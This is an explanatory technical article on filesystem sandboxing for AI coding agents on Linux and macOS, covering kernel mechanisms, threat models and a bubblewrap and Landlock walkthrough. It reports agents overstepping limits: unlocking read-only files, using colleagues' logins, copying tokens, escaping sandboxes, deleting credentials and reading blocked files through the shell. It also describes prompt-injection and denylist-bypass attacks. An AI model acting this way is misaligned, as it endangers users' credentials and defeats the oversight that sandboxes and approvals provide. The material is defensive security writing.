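# Filesystem sandboxes for untrusted code and AI agent commands on Linux and macOS

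## What a sandbox restricts and which parts of the operating system enforce it

A filesystem sandbox limits which files a program can read and change. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whether or not the program cooperates, and they also apply to any program it starts. Web browsers and phone apps have long run in sandboxes. Makers of AI coding tools adopted the same mechanisms more recently, because their products run shell commands on a developer's own computer.

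An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, most importantly a shell. It writes a command, reads the output, and then writes the next command. These commands are untrusted code, meaning code whose author or behaviour the user has no good reason to rely on. The model may get a command wrong. It may also read a web page or README file that contains an instruction and follow it as if the user had given it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

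A sandbox limits the effects of bad decisions but does nothing to improve the decisions themselves, which is a separate problem. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if nothing constrains its actions, while an attacker whose prompt injection succeeds gains nothing if the system refuses the resulting action.

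### The rights a command starts with

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run a project's tests. The shell starts a process (a running program with its own memory) under the developer's user ID. Any processes the test runner then starts, such as a compiler or a package's install script, run under the same ID, so the operating system gives them the developer's permissions. The install script can therefore read the private SSH key in the developer's home directory, which allows logins to other machines, and send it over the network. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced a sandbox for the coding agent Claude Code, gives the theft of SSH keys as its example and concludes that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access.

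A sandbox for an agent typically leaves one directory writable, the workspace, which is usually a code repository. Host programs, such as an editor extension, run outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary rights. An escape is any effect outside the boundary that the sandbox policy was meant to prevent. This definition deliberately includes cases where an agent writes a file in the workspace and a host program later executes it with the user's rights, even though the agent's own process stayed inside the sandbox.

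Many people run agents without any such limits. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports a survey of 68 agent users, fewer than 40% of whom ran their agents in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents mostly through his own network and university forums, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

### The kernel as the place to enforce limits

The kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out every file, network and process request. The processor stops ordinary programs from directly accessing the disk or another program's memory. To open a file, a program must make a system call, a request that transfers control to the kernel. A program can compute in its own memory without system calls, but it needs them to affect anything else on the machine.

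Rejecting dangerous commands by their text before they run doesn't work well, because many different commands can have the same effect, and the text of a command such as "run the tests" reveals little about what the tests do. Rashidi's review describes ShellSieve, which uses a language model to propose ways around lists of forbidden commands and then tests them. Tests of 1,709 lists from GitHub found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A check in the kernel doesn't depend on the command's wording, because it applies to the resulting request, such as a request to open a file for reading.

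### Discretionary and mandatory control

Unix systems already check every file request. Each file has an owner, a group and permission bits that determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. This is called discretionary access control because the owner of a file decides who may use it. A private SSH key's bits normally let only its owner read it. This protects the key from other accounts on a shared server, but any program the owner runs, such as a test suite, can still read it.

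The permission bits fail here because they distinguish between users, whereas the developer needs to distinguish between two programs run by the same user. The file's owner can also change the bits, so a process that runs with the owner's ID can loosen them again. In access systems where processes can pass rights around freely, no general procedure can decide whether a given right will ever leak to the wrong party.

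Mandatory access control (MAC) adds rules that the owner of a file or process cannot relax. Traditionally, an administrator writes these rules for the whole machine. Some newer mechanisms let an ordinary process impose rules on itself. These rules still count as mandatory here because neither the process nor its children can remove them.

### What a reference monitor has to satisfy

Such mechanisms are usually judged against the reference monitor, which was proposed in a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed an attacker with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. An agent's command also runs under a legitimate account, so it doesn't need to break in. A reference monitor checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs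 against a list of the references authorised for that program. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements. The monitor must check every access, since an untrusted program could exploit any path that skips it. It must be tamper-proof, or the program could rewrite it. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. He applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even while working on a user's behalf. The system was also too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded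 against it.

The US government's current security catalogue still includes these requirements in nearly Anderson's words, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows, though none of its low, moderate or high baselines includes them. Linux and macOS meet the first two requirements reasonably well but fall far short of the third. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any reachable part can undo the checks in every other part. A sandbox built on that kernel can be useful, but nobody has verified it in Anderson's sense.

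### The mechanisms

Chroot, the oldest tool, dates from Version 7 Unix in 1979. It gives a process a different root directory, so that every absolute path starts inside a chosen subtree. Linux generalised the idea with namespaces, which each give a group of processes its own view of one resource. Mount namespaces, added in Linux 2.4.19 in 2002, cover the arrangement of directory trees, while others cover process IDs or network devices.

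Chroot and mount namespaces needed administrator rights, which made them awkward for a tool that a developer starts from an ordinary shell. User namespaces removed that requirement. According to the Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, since Linux 3.8 (2013) an unprivileged process can create a user namespace and hold full administrator powers inside it, but none in the namespace it came from. It can use those powers to set up private mounts. When it opens a file, the kernel maps its user ID back to the original one before checking permissions, so a process that appears to be the administrator inside the namespace still has only the developer's rights to files on disk. The small program bubblewrap builds its sandboxes this way.

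Linux divides those administrator powers into separate capabilities. One permits setting the clock, another permits loading a kernel module, and a very broad one covers mounting filesystems. A capability inside a user namespace applies only to resources that the namespace governs, so its holder can mount a temporary filesystem in its own view but cannot set the machine's clock. Sandboxes drop the capabilities they don't need. They usually also set a flag named no_new_privs, which stops a process from gaining rights by launching a program that would otherwise run as the administrator.

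Seccomp filters system calls with a small program that the kernel runs at each call. The program receives the call's number and arguments. When a process asks to open a file, the filter receives only the memory address of the path and cannot read the path itself. This is deliberate, because another thread could change the path after the filter checks it and before the kernel uses it. Seccomp can therefore block all mounting, but it cannot allow one file and forbid another. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." Seccomp is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a program can reach.

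Linux security modules control access to individual files. Their framework grew out of a dispute over which security design Linux should adopt. The US National Security Agency had presented its own, SELinux, but Linus Torvalds preferred a common interface that competing projects could use. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the result. Just before the kernel accesses a file or another internal object, it calls a function in the module, known as a hook, which can refuse the access. By then the kernel has already turned the path into its internal record of the file, the inode, so a program gains nothing by swapping the name at the last moment. If the ordinary permission check fails, the kernel never calls the hook, so a module generally cannot grant access that the file's owner withheld. The exception is the capability logic, which can override a failed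 check.

SELinux attaches labels to processes and files and compares them under a policy for the whole system. AppArmor, a module with the same kind of hooks, uses profiles that list the paths a given program may use. Administrators normally maintain the SELinux policy and AppArmor profiles. Landlock, added in Linux 5.13 (2021), lets a process without special rights restrict itself. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) states that child processes inherit the restrictions, that later rules can only tighten them, and that file permissions and any other active module must also allow access. This is convenient for an agent because the program that launches a command can give up rights on the command's behalf without an administrator.

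On macOS the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt, which Apple introduced with Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007. The kernel checks a process's operations against a profile of allow and deny rules, and child processes inherit the same limits. macOS has neither seccomp nor Linux-style mount namespaces, so sandboxes there depend mostly on Seatbelt. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

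Container software such as Docker combines these parts: namespaces, a reduced set of capabilities, a seccomp filter, resource limits and a separate directory tree. Programs inside a container still make their system calls to the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which a hypervisor separates from the host. Anderson compared the two designs in 1972, as a shared operating system and a shared machine. Prasakis argues that the architecture of virtual machines favors them, because hostile code would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor before it could attack the host. He leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since the answer depends on which attacker one has in mind. Neither design protects a directory that the user has shared into it, so a virtual machine with write access to the whole home directory exposes the SSH key just as an unsandboxed shell does.

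### Hiding a file and refusing access to it

These mechanisms keep a process from a file in two ways. Namespaces and chroot can hide the file, so trying to open it produces the same "No such file or directory" error as a misspelt name. With permission bits, Landlock and Seatbelt, the path still leads to a real file, but the operating system refuses access and returns an error such as "Permission denied".

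When a sandbox hides files, its builder lists what goes in, so a credential file that nobody thought of stays out by default and its name does not leak. But Salaün calls namespaces "not designed for access-control" and notes that they lack fine-grained restrictions. A read-only mount refuses writes, but apart from such options, a process can do whatever ordinary permissions allow with the files it can see. Hiding also works on names, so it does not affect files that the process already had open when the sandbox was applied.

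Refusal can be much finer, for instance by allowing a program to read a directory tree while forbidding it to create files there. But every kind of operation needs its own check in the right place, because no rule can refuse an operation that isn't checked. Wright and colleagues found that the kernel's general permission function was not enough to control the creation of a directory, because the kernel had not yet passed along the new directory's name and mode when that function ran. They had to add a separate hook to check directory creation.

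Many programs treat a missing configuration file as normal and use their defaults, but being refused access to the file can make them stop. A sandbox on Linux often hides most of the home directory and refuses writes to much of what remains visible, while a sandbox on macOS has to rely on refusal.

### One request, from the program to the disk

The table lists the steps in order when a Linux process tries to open a file. It leaves out the kernel's checks that the process has permission to pass through each directory on the way to the file.

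| Step | What happens | Mechanism that acts | What the program receives if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The program makes the open system call and passes the address of a path | None yet | – |
| 2. Entry to the kernel | The kernel runs the filter on the call's number and arguments | Seccomp | An error of the filter's choosing, or termination |
| 3. Name lookup | The kernel follows the path from the process's root directory through its mounts | Chroot, mount namespace (hiding) | "No such file or directory" |
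| 4. Error checks | The kernel rejects impossible requests, such as writing to a read-only mount | Mount options | "Read-only file system" |
| 5. Ordinary permissions | The kernel compares the process's mapped user ID with the file's owner and permission bits | Discretionary control; a capability may override it | "Permission denied" |
| 6. Security hooks | Each active module may refuse | SELinux, AppArmor, Landlock | Usually "Permission denied" |
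| 7. Access | The kernel returns a file descriptor, the number the program uses for later reads, and fetches data from the disk as needed | None of the path checks above | – |

Landlock makes its decision at step 6 and attaches the resulting rights to the descriptor. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) specifies that these rights stay with the descriptor even if the process passes it to another process. On macOS, Seatbelt checks access after the kernel has resolved the path, and there is no equivalent of step 2. The table applies unchanged inside a container, where the host's kernel performs every step. In a virtual machine, the guest's kernel performs all seven steps, but the guest's disk is a file or shared directory on the host, which the virtual machine monitor opens under the host's own checks.

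## Deciding what the sandbox must stop

Whoever writes the policy that a sandbox enforces has to consider what might go wrong and what the machine holds. Anderson's time-sharing system had to withstand a hostile user. An agent's shell commands can do harm for at least four reasons, only two of which involve an attacker.

### Four sources of harm

Agents make mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. Another agent searched the entire home directory for a file that belonged to the project.

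Prompt injection lets an attacker direct the agent without an account on the machine. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, assume that this attacker can dictate the agent's commands and knows the rules meant to block those commands. The assumption is realistic because many projects keep their agent's settings in the same repository as the code.

A malicious dependency's script runs as part of a routine build, so the attack doesn't depend on manipulating the model. Running the build is sensible, and the developer would probably have done it too.

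A capable model may also try to get around a limit that blocks its task. Lim and Neo (2026) tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut 100 real coding sessions off partway and had each model continue them while another model played the user and made up the output of each command. In one scenario, the tested model had to edit a file but got an error that the file was read-only. In 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model, it tried to make the file writable or make the change another way.

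A file's read-only setting may just be left over from a careless copy, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written project rule against editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing either, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. No real file was at stake in the experiment, and the judge came from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Still, one transcript illustrates why ordinary permissions make a poor boundary. GPT-5.6 Terra found the file's macOS immutable flag and cleared it, which a file's owner is allowed to do.

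*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond harmless everyday requests. Each of its 500 scenarios contains traps, such as a file that the user has given no reason to delete. In one scenario, the user asked Claude Code to tidy up a directory that held some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials, and it deleted everything.

Across the full set of 500 scenarios that Qu and colleagues tested, the rate of such out-of-scope actions ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the agent product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. Rashidi gives the rate as up to 17.1%, but that figure comes from Claude Code running GLM-4.6 on 76 scenarios, after Qu and colleagues had removed a statement of what the user authorised.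 With the statement in place, the rate was 0.0%.

These numbers are rough. Qu and colleagues ran the agents with their permission checks off, and when a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of those the automatic rules had flagged turned out to be acceptable. On the smaller set, changing the random seed moved one model's rate from 21.1% to 6.6%. Stating the scope clearly still seems to help a good deal, but an agent can ignore it, as Kimi K3's behaviour shows.

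### What each source can damage

The sandbox has four things to protect: the secrecy of files, the integrity of files, credentials, and other machines. Most credentials are files too, but they need separate treatment because anyone who reads one can act elsewhere in the user's name. The table gives a typical harm for each combination.

| Source | Secrecy of files | Integrity of files | Credentials | Other machines |
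|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistake | Searches private directories for a project file | Deletes the wrong directory | Prints a key into a log | Runs a test against the production database |
| Prompt injection | Sends private source code to the attacker | Installs a program that gives the attacker lasting access | Sends the attacker a key | Attacks other systems from the laptop |
| Malicious dependency | Copies documents during a build | Changes the shell's start-up files | Reads the SSH key | Uses a stolen token to infect other packages |
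| Capable model past its limits | Opens files that the user asked it to leave alone | Unlocks and edits a protected file | Borrows a colleague's login | Copies access tokens to a server to restart a job |

Cases from the bottom row have been documented. Lim and Neo saw models use a colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, and they quote OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol copying tokens to a remote host. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that exploited a chain of flaws to leave their sandbox and break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

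Public complaints mostly concern damaged files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports about 13 agent products from February 2024 to March 2026, and 207 of them described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 44% involved overwriting, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets, and in 42% the harm reached beyond the project. The researchers attributed 130 of the 290 reports to a wrong action by the model and 21 to prompt injection.

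These counts can't be converted to rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. They probably also understate theft, because developers are less likely to notice a stolen key than a missing directory. Security researchers reported the cases that the affected users never discovered.

Git or a backup can restore an overwritten file, although 40% of the cases with a known outcome ended in at least some permanent loss. No backup can make a copied key secret again, so its owner has to revoke it and find out what was done with it in the meantime. A policy can therefore be fairly permissive about writes inside the workspace if a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot write, but it should be strict about reading secrets.

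Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary, whatever the reason for its hostility. That works well for file and network rules, since a rule that blocks deliberate theft also blocks the same access made by mistake. The source of harm does affect how strong the kernel boundary needs to be, because a malicious dependency might well try to exploit a kernel flaw, while a mistaken command is very unlikely to exploit one.

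### A worked example: one developer's laptop

Suppose a developer maintains an open-source package. Her laptop holds the repository, keys for a cloud account, and a token for publishing the package. She asks an agent to fix a failing test.

The task needs less access than the developer has. The agent's commands must read and change the source, run the compiler and tests, and download packages. They don't need to publish anything or use the cloud account. They also don't need access to the language model if the agent program contacts it from outside the sandbox.

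The publishing token in the settings file may be the most dangerous item on the laptop. Anyone who holds it can release a malicious version of the package that runs on the machines of everyone who installs it. The cloud keys may let their holder delete servers and backups that the developer couldn't restore from the laptop.

Besides hiding key files, the sandbox has to block the sockets of programs that use a key on behalf of others without revealing it. A socket is a local connection point that appears as a file. An SSH agent, a helper program unrelated to AI agents, signs login requests for any process that can connect to its socket. Docker's control socket is just as dangerous, since the service behind it can usually open any directory on the machine.

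If a task needs a credential, for instance to push a branch, a program outside the sandbox can hold it. Anthropic does this in the web version of Claude Code, where a proxy checks the branch before it attaches the real token.

In the table, "yes" means that the sandbox must impose the restriction. The dashes mark restrictions that don't apply.

| Item | Unreadable | Unwritable | Unreachable | Reason |
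|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | No | No | – | The task consists of changing them |
| Git hooks and Git settings in the repository | No | Yes | – | Git may later run commands from them with the developer's rights |
| Editor and agent settings in the repository | No | Yes | – | Host programs act on them |
| Password file in the repository | Yes | Yes | – | Tests should use dummy values |
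| Cloud keys, publishing token, SSH private key | Yes | Yes | – | A copied key cannot become secret again |
| Shell start-up files | Yes | Yes | – | They run in the next terminal and often contain tokens |
| Other projects and personal documents | Yes | Yes | – | The task does not need them |
| Compilers and system libraries | No | Yes | – | Other programs run them too |
| The sandbox's own settings | No | Yes | – | The agent could otherwise loosen the next session's limits |
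| Sockets of the SSH agent, password store and Docker | – | – | Yes | They give access without revealing a key |
| Package registry, downloads only | – | – | No | The build needs it, through an egress proxy |
| Publishing service, cloud account, production servers | – | – | Yes | Damage there outlasts the session |
| Local network and the rest of the internet | – | – | Yes | Stolen data could leave this way |

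### Three kinds of escape

A sandbox built to this table can still fail in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

In a *kernel escape*, untrusted code exploits a flaw in the kernel, or in the hypervisor if there is a virtual machine. All the protections in the table may then fail at once. An update fixes that flaw, and giving the sandbox its own kernel makes the next kernel flaw less useful to an attacker.

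In a *policy escape*, the kernel enforces its rules correctly but the rules grant too much. This can happen if the policy's author forgets to block the SSH agent's socket. Zhong and colleagues list a report of an agent leaking credentials that its user had shared with the sandbox. The program that builds the sandbox can also grant too much by accident, as in Leaky Vessels (CVE-2024-21626), a flaw Rashidi describes in runc, a program that starts containers. Containers are supposed to start with no access to the host's directories, but runc left a file descriptor open for one of them. A crafted container could use it to reach the host's files before the flaw was patched. Ordinary errors in writing a policy have received little study. According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers reviewed assumes an honest policy author and does not address such errors.

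In a *host-program escape*, the sandboxed process stays within its limits, but a program outside the sandbox acts on something the process wrote. In several of Zhong and colleagues' reports, agents were able to change the editor's security settings because the settings were stored in the writable project. Host programs can also act on untrusted files too early. Versions of Claude Code earlier than 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the developer had said whether to trust the project. In versions earlier than 2.0.65, a malicious repository could leak data, including API keys, before the developer answered. Anthropic has fixed both flaws. The files in those cases came with the repository, but a sandboxed command that can write to the workspace could plant similar ones.

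A virtual machine helps against kernel escapes but does little about the other two kinds. A typical sandbox would not have stopped Claude Code from deleting the credentials backup in Qu and colleagues' test, because it deliberately leaves the working directory writable. Only another backup or a way to undo the deletion would have helped. Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

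### Why approval prompts are not enough

Most agents ask the user before running a command that might do harm. This safeguard works only if people can judge the commands and have time to do so. Judging them is hard because a prompt shows the command rather than its effects, so the build with the malicious dependency looks like any other build. Zhong and colleagues found prompts that gave the user too little information in 31 of their reports, and automatic approval of everything in another 80.

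Chen and Lin cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept 93% of requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But it does mean a dangerous command arrives after a long run of safe ones, when the user has got used to clicking "approve".

Anthropic says that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The announcement gives no method, and the figure measures interruptions rather than harm prevented. A plausible explanation for the reduction is that Claude Code can run most commands inside a fixed boundary without asking, and asks the user only when a command needs something outside it.

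Some products instead let a model approve commands. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on these products. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that text hidden in an open-source library led the approving model to treat hostile code as a routine part of the project. The user had only asked for a security review, but the attacker's code ran on the user's machine. The attack worked on Linux against four versions of Claude Code between 2.1.116 and 2.1.199, and against Codex 0.142.4.

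The failed assumption was that a model can recognise dangerous commands while reading attacker-controlled text. Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies, but said the finding fell outside the companies' security disclosure policies. They also think it undermines the use of such agents for defensive security work. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees in the same article. He blames the practice of giving one process untrusted text, a shell and sensitive files with only a classifier as a guard, and recommends separating them. Both views support a boundary that does not depend on how the model classifies a command.

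### Why command filters are not enough

Chen and Lin's ShellSieve tests denylists, which are lists of forbidden commands. It searches the programs on a standard Debian Linux system for possible ways to perform any of seven file operations, such as reading, deleting or copying, and confirms them by running the commands in a bubblewrap sandbox. A denylist counts as fragile for an operation if it blocks one way of performing it but not another.

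The share of lists that Rashidi reports as fragile ranges from 69.0% to 98.6% across these seven operations. A fragile list would need 217 more commands on average to block reading completely. These results are a lower bound, because the language model cannot generate every bypass and the test leaves out network operations.

The study has to infer from the commands on each list what its author wanted to prevent, and some of the gaps are probably deliberate. A program with many harmless uses is hard to forbid without disrupting legitimate work, and Chen and Lin found that programs able to perform several operations got past more than twice as many lists as single-purpose ones. A denylist may stop a simple mistake, since a confused agent will often use the most obvious command. It is much weaker against an attacker or a model that keeps trying. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that read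 a file through the shell after the built-in reading tool had blocked access to it.

### How many agents have a sandbox, and how many people use one

Zhong and colleagues compared six major agents, five of which ship a sandbox for shell commands. Codex CLI and Cursor turn it on by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot leave it off until the user enables it, and OpenCode has none. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, whose protections vary even more. Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal research agent, limits only cost and the number of steps, while Codex combines command rules, a model that reviews approvals, and an operating-system sandbox on three platforms.

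Even a sandbox that is on by default may not apply to every command. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Codex and Cursor offer to run it again outside, so the approval prompt returns just when the sandbox has blocked something. In 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor, and repeated offers to run without protection pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

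Most of the 68 agent users in Prasakis's survey had no sandbox; 35 had never used one and 7 had stopped using one. Of those who had never used one, 60% had never considered it and about a quarter thought it not worth the effort. A third of the respondents worked in security, so use among developers in general may be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most often about network access and having to set up their tools again, followed by sharing files with the host.

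## Building the filesystem boundary on Linux

On Linux, the developer can use bubblewrap to enforce most of her laptop policy without administrator rights. Bubblewrap has no policy of its own, so the protection depends on the options the caller passes. Its README describes it as a tool for constructing sandboxes and "not a complete, ready-made sandbox". Codex CLI and Claude Code both use it on Linux. Landlock, the kernel module that lets a process restrict itself, can do part of the same job and offers finer control over individual operations.

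### From an empty root to a running command

Bubblewrap first creates a user namespace, then uses its privileges there to set up a mount namespace. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, the new root directory starts out empty. It is on a tmpfs (a filesystem held in memory) that is invisible from the host and disappears when the last process in the sandbox exits.

The caller fills this root with bind mounts, which make existing directories appear at other places in the tree. A bind mount copies nothing, so the developer's edits show up in the sandbox at once, and changes made in the sandbox show up in her editor. A bind mount can also be read-only. This setting applies to the mount, not the files, so the compiler's directory can be read-only for the agent's commands while the system's package manager still updates it from outside. When the tree is complete, bubblewrap detaches the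 host's old root, and no path inside the sandbox leads to a directory that the caller left out.

The sandbox needs its own `/tmp`, `/dev` and `/proc`. Its `/tmp` starts empty, because many programs leave temporary files and sockets in the host's. Its `/dev` is small and contains harmless devices such as `/dev/null`. The kernel publishes information about running processes under `/proc`, so a command with access to the host's `/proc` could list everything the developer is running, including any passwords on the command lines. Bubblewrap can create a process namespace, in which process numbers start again at 1, and mount a new `/proc` that lists only the sandbox's processes. The command then can't kill the developer's editor, because the editor has no process number in that namespace.

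The process that sets up the mounts has administrator capabilities in its namespace. If the tests inherited these capabilities, they could make the read-only mounts writable again. Bubblewrap drops every capability before it starts the command, unless the caller asks it to keep some. It also sets `no_new_privs` to disable programs such as `sudo`. Bubblewrap's README calls such programs the traditional way out of a chroot.

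A command can still create another user namespace and gain new capabilities inside it. It can't use them to make inherited read-only mounts writable, because the kernel locks those mounts. But they do let the command reach more kernel code, which is a risk if that code has a flaw.

The seccomp filter is installed last because a filter that forbids mounting would block the mounts that build the sandbox. Bubblewrap doesn't include a filter, and according to Debian's manual page, the caller has to supply one as a compiled program. A command line typed by hand therefore usually runs without one. The caller should also close its open files before starting bubblewrap, because a file descriptor that the command inherits works regardless of the mounts, as the runc flaw in Leaky Vessels showed.

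### One command line, option by option

Suppose the developer's project is in `/home/ana/parser` and the agent wants to run `make test`. The launcher could start the tests like this:

```
bwrap \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-ipc --unshare-net \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc /etc \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
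  --bind /home/ana/parser /home/ana/parser \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/parser/.git /home/ana/parser/.git \
  --chdir /home/ana/parser \
  --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin \
  --new-session --die-with-parent \
  make test
```

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--unshare-user`, `--unshare-pid`, `--unshare-ipc`, `--unshare-net` | Create namespaces for user IDs, process numbers, shared memory and network devices; the mount namespace needs no option |
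| `--ro-bind` for `/usr` and `/etc` | Shows compilers, libraries and system settings read-only |
| `--symlink` | Recreates the links that most distributions have in the root directory |
| `--proc`, `--dev`, `--tmpfs` | Mount a fresh `/proc`, a minimal `/dev` and an empty `/tmp` |
| `--bind` | Makes the workspace readable and writable |
| `--ro-bind` for `.git` | Lays a read-only mount over the repository's Git data |
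| `--chdir` | Starts the command in the workspace |
| `--clearenv`, `--setenv` | Remove the inherited environment variables, which may contain tokens, and set only the search path |
| `--new-session` | Disconnects the command from the developer's terminal |
| `--die-with-parent` | Kills the sandbox if the program that launched it exits |

Bubblewrap applies filesystem options in the order given, according to Debian's manual. Swapping the two workspace lines would therefore make `.git` writable, because the writable mount would cover the read-only one.

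Without the `--new-session` option, a sandboxed program may be able to insert characters into the terminal's input, and the developer's own shell could then read them as if she had typed them. Debian's manual recommends either this option or a seccomp filter that blocks the operation. Recent kernels normally let only administrators perform it, although the system's owner can change that setting.

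With this command, `make` and everything it starts can read the system's programs, the settings in `/etc` and the project. They can write to the project except for `.git`, to the private `/tmp`, and to the in-memory root, whose contents disappear afterwards. They see only their own processes and a loopback network device that connects to nothing outside the sandbox. The directory `/home/ana` exists only because bubblewrap had to create a path to the project, and it contains nothing else. The SSH key and the publishing token do not exist inside the sandbox.

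Two tasks from the laptop policy now fail. The tests can't download packages without a connection to an egress proxy, and Git can't record a commit because its data is read-only.

### Why a read-only disk does not protect secrets

Listing every directory that a build needs takes effort. Developers often install compilers and language runtimes in their home directories, and builds fail without them. Many tools therefore mount the whole disk read-only with `--ro-bind / /` and then make the workspace writable.

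The read-only mount protects integrity well. The kernel blocks every write outside the workspace, so the command can't delete another project or add a line to the shell's start-up file. But the mount doesn't block reads, so the command can still read the SSH key, cloud credentials and private documents, just as it could without a sandbox.

Blocking network access reduces the risk of leaking secrets but doesn't remove it. The agent reads each command's output, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code sends the files Claude reads to the model provider whether or not a sandbox is active. If a test prints a key in an error message, the key can leave the laptop with that output.

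Unix sockets are another gap. A read-only view of the whole disk leaves the SSH agent's and Docker's sockets usable, because connecting to a socket doesn't count as writing to the filesystem. A network namespace doesn't block these connections either, because programs find the sockets by path. The launcher has to leave the sockets out of the view or block the connections some other way.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* shows how to hide secrets from sandboxed commands in Claude Code. Users can deny reads of particular directories, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, or deny reads of the whole home directory and then re-allow the project. Denying particular directories breaks fewer builds but leaves secrets stored elsewhere readable. Denying the home directory is safer for untrusted code, but developers will probably have to add exceptions for their compilers and package caches.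 Neither option removes credentials from the environment variables that sandboxed commands inherit by default, but a separate setting strips Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials.

A mount also needs an existing path to attach to. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone sandbox runtime, which can wrap all of Claude Code, builds its list of protected files once at launch, so it misses any repository the session creates later.

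### How Landlock decides

Landlock restricts operations on the directory tree without changing the tree itself. A process first creates a ruleset and lists the access rights that the ruleset handles, such as reading files, writing them or creating directories. The ruleset denies these rights by default and doesn't affect any others. The process then adds rules, each allowing some of the handled rights on one file or below one directory. Finally, it applies the ruleset to itself.

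The explicit list protects programs from changes in the kernel. Without it, a kernel update that added new restrictions might apply them to old rulesets and break a working program. Salaün describes the list as a contract between the kernel and the program. The one exception is moving or linking a file between directories, which every ruleset denies unless a rule allows it, whether or not the list includes it.

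Each ruleset that a process applies adds a layer. For a layer *i*, let *Hᵢ* be the set of rights that it handles. The kernel allows right *a* on a file *f* if the following holds for every layer:

*a* is not in *Hᵢ*, or layer *i* has a rule on *f* or on a directory above *f* that grants *a*.

One matching rule is enough within a layer, but every layer must allow the access. Suppose the launcher's ruleset handles reading and writing, allows reading below `/usr`, and allows both below `/home/ana/parser`. The tests can't open the SSH key, because no rule covers it or any directory above it. If the test runner then adds a layer that allows only reads in the project, its children lose the right to write there and can't regain it, because later layers can only remove rights.

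Under this scheme, a rule can't make an exception below a directory that another rule in the same layer allows. If one rule allows writing in the workspace, no other rule in that layer can protect `.git`. The launcher would have to grant rights separately on each of the other entries in the workspace, and the tests then couldn't create new files at its top level. With bubblewrap, one extra read-only mount is enough to protect `.git`.

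New processes and threads inherit the layers of the thread that creates them. A layer added later doesn't apply to threads that are already running unless the program requests it, which requires Linux 7.0 or later. A launcher should therefore apply its rules before it starts other threads, or in a child process just before the command runs. It should also use few layers, because the kernel refuses to add more than 16 to a thread, and an agent, a shell and a test runner may each add their own.

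When bubblewrap and Landlock are used together, bubblewrap has to set up its mounts first, because a thread under Landlock's filesystem rules can't mount anything or replace its root. A small program inside the bubblewrap sandbox can then apply the Landlock rules and start the command.

### What each version of Landlock added

Landlock's interface has numbered ABI versions. The table combines Salaün's man page and kernel documentation. The last column gives the behaviour on kernels with an older ABI version.

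| ABI | Linux | New control | Before this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Reading, writing, executing, creating and deleting files | – |
| 2 | 5.19 | Moving and linking files between directories | Always refused under Landlock |
| 3 | 6.2 | Truncating files, which means cutting off their contents | Always allowed |
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections, by port number | Always allowed |
| 5 | 6.10 | Special commands to devices | Always allowed |
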